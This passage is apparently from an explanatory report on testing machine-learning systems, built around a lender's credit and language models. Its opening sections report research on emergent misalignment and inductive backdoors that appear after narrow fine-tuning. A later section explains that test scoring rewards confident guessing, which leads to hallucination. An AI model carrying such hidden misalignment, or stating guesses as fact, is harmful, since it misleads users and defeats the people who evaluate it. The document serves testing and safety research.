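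Other groups have found patterns of activity inside models that fit this account. Betley and colleagues describe one, called a "toxic persona" feature, that becomes stronger when a model is trained on insecure code and then appears when the model answers unrelated questions. Suppressing such patterns can substantially reduce the misalignment, but Betley and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

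The format of a question also affected the results. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of code, and some models that had seemed unaffected in ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers in this format. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one kind of document should therefore also ask it unrelated questions in the format of those documents.

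Harmless fine-tuning examples can also have unexpected effects. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. A model fine-tuned on facts that were individually harmless but together matched the life of a notorious historical figure took on that figure's outlook. In some experiments, the bad behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data, and a person reading those data would have found nothing objectionable.

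Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used examples closer to what a business might choose. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose, in separate right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation screening. Another model then rated how far left or right the fine-tuned model's answers were on other topics. For a question $p$, the shift is the difference between two average ratings:

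$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, \text{fine-tuned}) - \bar{s}(p, \text{original})$$

Right-leaning economics moved most topics to the right, and left-leaning economics moved them to the left, including criminal justice and some everyday subjects such as food. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the change.

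A political identity may not explain all of it. Graham and colleagues also asked questions that probed for extreme views and rated the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. On questions about hard-left views, the original model scored 0.11 and the left-leaning model 0.37, but the right-leaning model also rose to 0.31. Fine-tuning may also have made the models less restrained in general.

Even the tone of the examples can matter. Another of their datasets contained accurate food safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. The model trained on it challenged users' dangerous delusions less firmly, and its average pushback score was 0.58 instead of 0.74. Training on marketing copy for supplements had nearly the same effect. The lender could see this problem if it fine-tuned its model on its own cheerful advertising.

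When Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original model's prompt, its answers moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, though not as far. A developer can get an early warning with little computation by doing the same before fine-tuning and checking the answers to unrelated questions. Because fine-tuning moves the answers further, even a small shift is a reason to look more closely, and seeing no shift is only mildly reassuring.

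### How far the experiments carry over to ordinary training

Critics doubt that these experiments resemble the way companies train their main models. Graham and colleagues discuss Minder and colleagues' argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic proxy for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. Betley and colleagues report supporting evidence from another group, which found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to produce emergent misalignment, and that a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the datasets in this research were generated at least partly by other language models.

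However, the political shifts that Graham and colleagues measured persisted when they mixed in generic data. The objection is strongest against claims about how a large developer trains a model from scratch. But businesses commonly fine-tune a finished model on a few hundred examples of their own, which is much the same as what the experimenters did. The goblin case also shows that the effects of a narrow reward can spread during a large developer's normal training, although the result there was only a verbal tic.

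*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies still measure misalignment with the original method, in which a language model rates the answers to a small set of questions from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The percentage of misaligned answers depends on the questions, the rating model and the cut-offs, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. So the 20% for GPT-4o is not an estimate of how often it would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

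Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls barely changed, which is good evidence that the content of the answers causes the effect.

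They also found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. One might deceive people while another gives dangerous advice, so a developer would need to look for different things in each case. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, with a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance, as were those among the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues retrained.

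### Confident guesses

People say a language model hallucinates when it states something false fluently and confidently. In 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and testing are enough to explain much of this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training. A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but private people's birthdays follow no rule, so it can learn one only from a text that states it. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

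Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model can answer 60 of the questions reliably, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60, whereas if it guesses, it will on average score 70 and make 30 false statements. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score, or uses the same scoring as a reward signal, will end up with a model that guesses.

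Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model's expected score falls to 40, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

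A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it answers wrongly, because it may also decline to answer. In an article on the paper, OpenAI reported that its older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions in a factual test correctly and 75% wrongly. Its GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The older model therefore scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

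Changing the scoring helps only if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones, and it does not correct falsehoods the model learned from its training text. The scoring is still a possible cause that the lender's developer can check. The nurse may ask the language model why the lender refused her, although it has no access to the credit model's workings. If its graders rewarded helpful-sounding explanations and never rewarded "I don't have that information", it is likely to give a plausible reason, such as too many recent credit applications.

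### Personal traits inferred from ordinary text

A language model can also correctly infer personal details that nobody gave it. What people write depends partly on their age, their work and where they live, so a model predicts text better if it picks up clues to these details. The first stage of training, which teaches the model to predict text, therefore favors learning these clues, even if developers don't aim for this.

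In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked several language models to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% within three guesses. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Standard anonymisation software lowered the accuracy but left many attributes recoverable, because clues like "hook turn" contain no name or address to delete.

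Human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the 85% accuracy applies to people whose comments held clues that a careful reader could find. Accuracy for a random writer would probably be lower. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and researchers have moved from inferring traits to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that language models could link pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them far more often than earlier automated methods.

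The fine-tuning experiments show some of the associations involved. Graham and colleagues trained one model on answers that expressed a preference for country music and had no political content. The model then gave much more extreme answers to questions about hard-right views. A model that connects music with politics in this way may also guess a person's politics from the songs they mention.

An applicant can therefore reveal things to the lender that she never entered on the form. If the nurse writes that she can only talk after her night shift and is still getting used to the cold again, the language model's summary for the loan officer might describe her as a hospital worker who has recently returned from abroad. Both inferences are correct, but the loan officer may think the nurse stated them herself. The developer can find such additions by comparing the summary with her messages. The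 developer can then delete the remark about the cold and run the model again to see whether the summary still mentions a return from abroad.

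## Writing down the expected outcome before testing

After repairing a fault, a developer still has to test the model, and should write down what would count as a wrong output before running the case. Once a loan officer has seen the nurse's score of 12%, they can easily find reasons for it, such as a short file or a recent move, but a score of 3% would have seemed just as reasonable.

Software testers call such a statement an expected result. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 1* (2022) defines this as the "observable predicted behaviour" of the thing being tested under specified conditions.

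### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is what a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. For a payroll program, the tester can work out the tax by hand and compare it with the output. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) lists other possible oracles, including a similar program and a human expert. It uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a test has passed, and treats this as the main challenge in testing AI.

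*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the problem to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" systems. It is especially common with learned models, because developers often choose machine learning when nobody can write down the rule. If loan officers could state each applicant's chance of default, the lender could program their method and would not need to train a model.

Every loan in a held-out test has a recorded outcome, so *Software Testing for Machine Learning* seems to go too far in claiming that nobody can specify a learned system's output in advance. But one borrower's outcome cannot confirm a predicted percentage, and applicants whom the lender refused or the tester made up have no recorded outcome.

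The recorded answers, usually called "ground truth", can also be wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) notes that ground truth does not necessarily match the real-world value. The lender's records of default may be wrong in this way.

### Six forms of expectation

A developer can often say something about the right answer without knowing it. The table gives one example of each form of expectation for the lender, with invented numbers.

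| Form | The lender's expectation |
|---|---|
| A known answer | The system refuses an applicant with a predicted chance of 10.1% and accepts one with exactly 10% |
| A permitted range | An applicant with a steady salary, no debts and ten years of credit history without a missed payment gets between 1% and 6% |
| An output that must not change | Moving an application from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. changes the predicted chance by at most 0.1 percentage points |
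| An output that may move in only one direction | Adding a missed payment never lowers the predicted chance |
| An inference the model must never draw | The language model's summary never mentions a health condition that the applicant did not state |
| A case in which the model must abstain | If fewer than 100 past borrowers resemble the applicant, the model gives no percentage and a loan officer decides |

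Testers rarely know the correct output of the credit model in advance, but the lender's cut-off rule gives definite answers. Cases close to the cut-off are worth testing because a programmer can easily write "10% or more" instead of "more than 10%".

The expected range comes from loan officers' experience, so an output outside it does not prove that the model is wrong. Björkegren and Grissen found that phone records predict repayment, which the officers would probably not have guessed. The developer has to investigate both the model and the expectation, and should record any change to the expectation along with the reason. Without that record, the developer may be tempted to widen the range until the model passes.

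The expectations about the hour and the missed payment are metamorphic relations, rules for how an output should respond to a known change in the input. If $x$ is the original application, $x'$ the changed one and $f$ the model, they are

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') \ge f(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance, here 0.1 percentage points. Neither requires anyone to know the correct value of $f(x)$. The nurse's score would have been 9% instead of 12% without the effect of the hour, so it breaks the first rule whatever her true chance of default is.

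The developer also has to decide what else changes along with the chosen feature. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *CAFÉ*, give the example of a default-risk model that uses an applicant's income, credit score, location and commuting distance. A new policy forbids using location, so the developer removes its direct influence on the prediction. A test that changes only the location then passes, because the prediction stays the same. But when an applicant moves house, her commuting distance changes too, which changes her predicted risk.

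Their version of the expectation therefore includes a list of the features that depend on location. The tester changes the location, recalculates those features and compares the two predictions. Income stays fixed, because in their example it is related to location only through a common cause. The test averages the size of the change over a set $T$ of applicants:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \left| f(x'_{1}) - f(x'_{0}) \right| \le \delta$$

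Here $x'_0$ and $x'_1$ are the same applicant in two different locations. $I$ uses absolute values so that opposite changes don't cancel out. If a move raises one applicant's risk by three points and lowers another's by three, the plain average is zero, but $I$ is three points. The method only measures the influence, so $\delta$ has to come from the developer or the policy.

Expectations about direction also need care. More missed payments should not make a borrower look safer, but a larger number of earlier loans could mean either experience or too much debt. A developer who guesses the direction may introduce an error into a model that was right.

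A forbidden inference is a failure even if it is true. For example, if an applicant writes that she missed a call because she was at the hospital, a summary that describes her as ill breaks the lender's rule. This expectation covers only what appears in the output. To find out whether health affects the credit score without being mentioned, the developer needs a test like the one for location.

Under the abstention rule, the model would have given no percentage for the nurse, because only about 40 past borrowers had a history like hers, and a loan officer would have decided her case instead. The lender chooses both the threshold of 100 and the definition of "resemble". If it makes either too strict, loan officers will have to decide most of the 50,000 applications.

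### Whose expectation it is

*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) observes that many desirable properties are hard to state formally and often require knowledge of the field. A developer may know how to write the rule about missed payments but need a loan officer to judge whether it is true.

The review also reports an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle. For the lender, the end user is the loan officer who reads the score. This view would leave out the nurse, who has the most to lose but never uses the system.

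Designers' own specifications are not enough either. Raji and colleagues point out that a product can do everything its vendor claims and still not solve the problem, if the vendor chose the wrong claims. But they reject "meeting stakeholder expectations" as a definition of a working product, which they consider too broad because it mixes performance with wider ethical questions.

Suppose that people who apply for loans at night really do default more often. The model's designer expects it to use the hour of application because that improves accuracy. A loan officer might consider the hour irrelevant, and a nurse who works night shifts expects that nobody will hold them against her. A test can measure how much the hour affects her score, but the lender has to decide which of these expectations to adopt, and it should record whose it chose and whose it rejected.

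In its 2025 specification, ISO/IEC defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves to be affected, which includes the nurse. It says that testers "should" identify and document the relevant stakeholders, which in standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Users usually form their expectations of a language model by trying it on a few questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Respondents in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. After seeing how a model had answered a different question, they could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

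For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the model's answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to produce a change. The changes were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the responses, predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81. A simple formula that used only whether that answer was right reached 0.60. BERT also predicted that wrong answers change people's estimates more often than right ones, with an average probability of 46% against 32%.

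People's generalisations can be reasonable and still be wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that a basic arithmetic question would also be answered correctly, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost identical wording.

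These mistakes matter because people decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its use that people devote to question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model can do worse on this measure. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind, and its users assume that it can do all three. If they ask it 100 questions of each type, it gets 200 out of 300 right, while the first model gets everything right.

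Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them. A model scored well if BERT predicted that people would be confident about the questions the model got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

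The evidence for this is thin. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and making fewer mistakes does not raise it. The two scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. All eight models are also several generations old, so their ranking is a poor guide to current models. The survey is better evidence that people generalise in consistent ways, although Vafa and colleagues note that these habits may change as people learn more about the models.

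The risk for the lender is that a loan officer who sees the language model summarise ten applications well will assume it can also explain why the credit model refused someone. The developer can ask loan officers what they would use the language model for and write down what it should do in each case, including when it should decline to answer.

### What testing standards require

ISO/IEC's 2025 specification requires testers to follow the existing standards for software rather than a separate test process for AI. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 2* (2021), a test case consists of preconditions, inputs and expected results, and it passes if the actual results match the expected ones. An input with no expected result is therefore not a complete test case. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 3* (2021)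 provides templates for documenting test cases.

"Observable predicted behaviour" can include a range, a direction or a refusal to answer as well as an exact value, so all six of the lender's expectations seem to qualify as expected results.

Under these requirements, an expected result can come from a specification "or another source", and the information behind a test case can be an undocumented understanding of what the system should do. A lender could satisfy both definitions with expectations that one developer quickly made up. Organisations can also claim "tailored conformance", which allows them to skip requirements if they describe what they changed and why.

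Other parts of the AI series cover more specific kinds of testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), on verification and validation, was still a draft in February 2026. Part 8 is about systems that generate text in response to prompts, so it is the most relevant to the lender's language model.

### Can anyone specify an open-ended system?

Critics can object that this approach suits a credit score but not a language model, which people use for tasks nobody listed beforehand. Vafa and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. A business owner who wants help answering clients' emails will find no standard test for that task, and creating one for every possible task is infeasible.

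The objection holds for complete specifications, but some expectations apply to every conversation. The lender can require that a summary not add a health condition without foreseeing everything applicants might write.

There is also some experimental evidence that an incomplete specification can be useful. Mazhar and Galhotra compared their test with existing checks, using models from which developers had tried to remove a feature's influence. Given two such models, their test correctly identified the one that the feature still influenced more in 92% to 93% of cases, compared with 71% for the best existing check. On census data, they specified only a rough order in which the features could affect one another, and the test still flagged every model it should have and none of the clean controls.

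Their specification could also contain some errors. Listing nonexistent links between features caused false alarms but did not hide failures. Leaving out a real link is more dangerous, because the tester then holds fixed a feature that should change. The experiments mostly used models that predict from tables, and they tested for one property at a time, so they support the argument about language models only by analogy.

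A model can also meet a partial specification and still be useless. A model that gave every applicant the same estimate of 5% would satisfy the lender's expectations about the range, the hour and the missed payment. A test on held-out data would reveal this flaw if it measured how well the model ranks borrowers.

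## Testing outputs when the right answer is unknown

The lender cannot tell whether its prediction for a refused applicant is right, but it can run the model on two versions of her application and check whether the predictions are consistent with each other. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998, and testers now use it widely to address the test oracle problem. The method relies on expected relationships between outputs, called metamorphic relations, such as the lender's rule about missed payments.

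### The procedure

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big), \qquad n \ge 2$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the inputs. In words, whenever the inputs are related in the way $\mathcal{R}_i$ describes, the outputs must be related in the way $\mathcal{R}_o$ describes. The work goes in five steps:

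1. Choose a relation that any correct model would satisfy.
2. Take an existing input and transform it, so that the old and new versions meet the input condition.
3. Run the model on both versions with the same settings.
4. Compare the outputs and record a violation if they break the output condition.
5. Find out what caused each violation.

Finally, a person usually has to work out why a test failed. The model may be wrong, but the relation may also be false for that case, or the transformation may have changed more than the tester intended. If the outputs are free text, the comparison can also be wrong, because a program has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

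### The lender's 2,000 pairs

The lender's developer expects that earning more will not make a borrower look riskier. They take 2,000 applications, raise the income in each by 10%, leave every other column alone and run the model on both versions. If $x$ is the original application and $x'$ the changed one, the relation is

$$x'_{\text{income}} = 1.1\, x_{\text{income}} \ \text{ and } \ x'_j = x_j \text{ for every other column } j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \le f(x)$$

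Of the 2,000 pairs, 46 (2.3%) break the rule. In one of them, income rises from 40,000 to 44,000 and the predicted chance of default rises from 9.7% to 10.4%. The lender would accept this applicant at the lower income and refuse them at the higher one.

A model can violate monotonicity even if its training data do not. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five past borrowers. Among them, a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan, and a small decision tree classifies all five correctly. Yet for a childless applicant with an income of 30,000, the tree recommends a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium loan if it is 10.

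Suppose the developer goes through the 46 violations. The application has a column for debt as a share of income, which the transformation did not update. Someone with debts of 10,000 has a ratio of 25% on an income of 40,000 but 22.7% on 44,000, so the changed application was inconsistent. When the developer recalculates that column, nine violations disappear. The developer should also rerun the 1,954 pairs that passed, since the same mistake could have hidden a violation.

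In six other pairs, the applicant had stated an income without proof. A higher unproven figure may be an exaggeration, and people who exaggerate may default more often, so the relation might not hold for those pairs. The remaining 31 look like faults in the model.

If the relation is true for those 31 applicants, at least one prediction in each pair is wrong, but the test does not show which one or by how much. If the 2,000 applications are a representative sample, the 2.3% suggests that about 1,150 of the year's 50,000 applicants would get a higher predicted risk if their form showed 10% more income, though a sample of this size leaves some uncertainty. The 2.3% is not an error rate for the model's predictions. An income rise of 5% or 50% could produce a different count.

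Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can make nearly the same mistake about both versions of a case, and comparing the two predictions won't reveal it. Suppose the nurse's predicted chance of default falls from 12% to 11.5% when her income rises. The pair satisfies the relation, but if her real chance of default is 3%, both predictions are far too high.

The wording of the relation also matters. Sharma and Wehrheim call monotonicity "weak" if all other features are held fixed and "strong" if they may differ in any way. Under the strong version, the lender's model would have to rate a rich applicant with five missed payments at least as safe as a poorer one with none. Lenders would normally want the weak version, which *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) defines in the same way but calls "individual monotonicity".

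Random applications may also miss cases where a model breaks the rule. Sharma and Wehrheim therefore train a decision tree to imitate the model, and use a logic solver to find a pair of inputs for which the tree breaks the rule. They then try that pair on the real model. If the real model follows the rule, they add its answers to the tree's training data and eventually retrain the tree. In tests on 90 models, this method could find violations more effectively and efficiently than methods that generate inputs largely at random.

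### Language models

Behavioural test suites for language go back to CheckList, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents as a grid for testers to fill in. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation. The columns are simple examples with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should move the output in a particular direction. The second and third columns come from metamorphic testing.

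The team tried CheckList on commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Microsoft and Amazon services failed every time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's result in 20.8% of cases. These services are long out of date. Another team used CheckList to find new faults in a commercial model it was responsible for and had already tested extensively.

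More recent work automates the changes to the input. In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o had to answer a question using only a short passage, or reply "unknown". The passage stated that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o replied "unknown". With random spaces added to the text, it replied "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage does not say so. A tester can see that extra spaces should not change the answer without checking either point.

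LLMORPH is an open-source tool for running such tests in bulk. The user supplies a model, a list of texts without answers, a task and a set of relations. The tool changes the texts, runs the model and reports each pair and whether it broke the relation. Each text usually needs only two or three calls to a language model.

Cho and colleagues first built the tool for their larger study of metamorphic testing, for which they searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran 561,267 tests on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. All three are now more than two years old and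 several generations behind, so the failure rates are better evidence about the method than about current models.

On average, the models' outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied more by task, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relationships. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

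Many of these violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They picked three from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones. The true failure rate therefore cannot be calculated as 62% of the 18%. In their paper on the tool, they report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

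The most common cause was a bad transformation, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Many of the others came from how the program compared answers. It scored how similar two answers were in meaning and counted them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8, but it often failed to match "unknown" with a longer answer that meant the same thing. It also treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers to the question of how Charles II was related to Charles I. Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for the input.

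The texts came from datasets with recorded answers, so the researchers could also measure how many wrong answers the method fails to detect. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the model still satisfied the relation, and in another 10% the original answer was wrong and the model broke the relation. The method therefore missed roughly three in four of the wrong original answers. Some of these may have been right answers worded differently from the recorded ones, but that cannot explain the result on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because the model chooses from three fixed labels. On that task, 23% of tests passed despite a wrong original answer, while only 6% had a wrong original answer and failed.

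In about 11% of tests, the model answered the original input correctly but the relation still broke. False alarms aside, this suggests that the model got the changed version wrong, an error that checking against the recorded answers could not reveal.

A test can also pass or fail by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had failed and ran them nine more times. Counting the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten and 28% failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too confident, since 38% failed in five runs or fewer and the tests that had passed were not rerun.

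### The method in 2026

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies available by the end of April 2026. Seventy apply metamorphic testing to language models, 34 use language models to help with the testing, and some do both. The number of studies has grown quickly since 2024, and they now cover invented facts, bias, computer code and systems that look up documents before answering.

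The reviewers, including Chen, who introduced the method, acknowledge its weaknesses. A relation that is too weak misses important failures, one that is too strong produces false alarms, and for open-ended tasks it is hard to tell whether a relation is too weak or too strong. Even paraphrasing a question can legitimately change the right answer. A model that repeats the same falsehood however the question is worded will pass the test. Many studies run each test only once or a few times and define failure differently, so their failure rates are hard to compare.

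Language models can help invent relations. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of a program for thermal-hydraulic safety design in which a language model was prompted to check its own suggestions and revise them after expert feedback. It found all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 more. In an earlier study, though, many of ChatGPT's suggestions were vague or wrong. An incorrect relation that sounds plausible wastes time because someone has to investigate every violation of it.

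Most research tests single answers, but many newer systems take a series of actions. Some researchers test these systems by comparing the final results instead of the wording. If a user rephrases a request to book a flight, the system may describe its work differently, but it should still book the same flight.

### Setting several models against each other

In differential testing, the tester gives several models the same input, without transforming it, and investigates when they disagree. If three credit models put the nurse's chance of default at 4%, 5% and 12%, at least two are wrong.

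Agreement between models is less informative, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models frequently give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

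*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives newer evidence from 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. On those questions, any model that was wrong disagreed with one that was right, so a tester who sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have missed errors on at most 1.6% of the questions. With 15 models, though, the lawyer might have had a great deal to read. Comparing models' answers is therefore more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them by majority vote.

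The lender would gain little by comparing two models trained on its own 100,000 loans. Both would have learned from the same 40 or so borrowers like the nurse and could easily make the same mistake about her. It would be more useful to compare the lender's model with one trained on another lender's loans, or with an estimate a loan officer made before seeing the score.

### Changing a protected attribute

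A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that discrimination law covers. A counterfactual test changes this attribute in an otherwise identical input and checks whether the output changes. It is a metamorphic test in which the output should stay the same. The developer can run it on thousands of applications or on the nurse's file alone.

Changing one field can make a form describe a person who could not exist. Suppose the nurse's form records ten years of work abroad, ending last year, and the developer changes her age to 19. The form now implies that she started work at eight. The model's training data included no such borrower, so its output may depend more on the impossible combination than on how it treats young people.

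*FairLay-ML* (2024) has an example from census data in which one column records a person's sex and another records whether they are a husband or a wife. A tester who changes "Male" to "Female" but leaves "Husband" alone may find discrimination that disappears once the second column is changed too. An incomplete change can also hide real discrimination, because a model may give the same output when only the sex changes and a different one when the related columns change with it.

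One remedy is to forbid impossible combinations. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests rules such as "nobody below a certain age is married". Another is to recalculate whatever depends on the attribute, as Mazhar and Galhotra did with commuting distance. *FlipTest* (2019) pairs individuals in one group with counterparts in the other instead of editing single fields. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method that pairs members of two groups so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible.

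Each remedy depends on a judgement about which other values should change along with the sensitive attribute. If women in the lender's data work part-time more often than men, changing sex alone tests whether the model uses sex directly, while changing working hours as well tests whether women end up worse off through that related column. A developer may need both tests and should report which one they ran. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) treats the problem as open, because no existing technique guarantees realistic test cases and it is uncertain whether changing only the sensitive attribute is ever enough.

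### Whether repairs carry over

A developer who finds violations can correct the answers and train the model on the corrected versions. The model may then behave better in general, or it may have learned only to pass those tests.

In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) asked language models loaded questions, such as whether men or women are lazier, and reworded them in six ways that kept the meaning. GPT-4o mini declined to choose when asked that question directly, but picked men when the researchers added a loosely related sentence before the question.

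They then fine-tuned three small open models on 385 loaded questions and their reworded versions, each paired with a neutral reply, mixed with an equal number of ordinary factual questions. On 385 different loaded questions and their variants, the share of unbiased answers rose from 54.7% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two models reached similar levels. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Putting seven examples of good replies in the prompt, which requires no training, made both Llama models worse and helped only the third model.

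However, the new questions used the same three sentence patterns and six kinds of rewording as the training questions. The models also learned stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and the ordinary questions did not compare social groups. The results therefore cannot show whether the models would now refuse a legitimate question, such as whether men or women live longer.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tested more directly whether repairs spread. They trained models on CheckList tests while leaving out one behaviour, such as coping with typing errors, and then tested that behaviour. They also left out whole classes of related behaviours. To measure the results, they combined the share of behavioural tests passed, $s$, with the model's ordinary held-out score, $a$:

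$$G = \frac{2\,s\,a}{s + a}$$

$G$ is low if either number is low. The table shows it for the simplest way of training on ordinary examples and tests together.

| Task | Before training on tests | Behaviours included in training | Behaviours left out | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
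| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

On all three tasks, the models improved greatly on the behaviours included in training. Much of the gain carried over to behaviours they had not been trained on for sentiment, but little did for duplicate questions and none for reading comprehension. The models were versions of BERT. Today's language models are much larger and may generalise better, but the differences between tasks are a reason to measure the effect each time.

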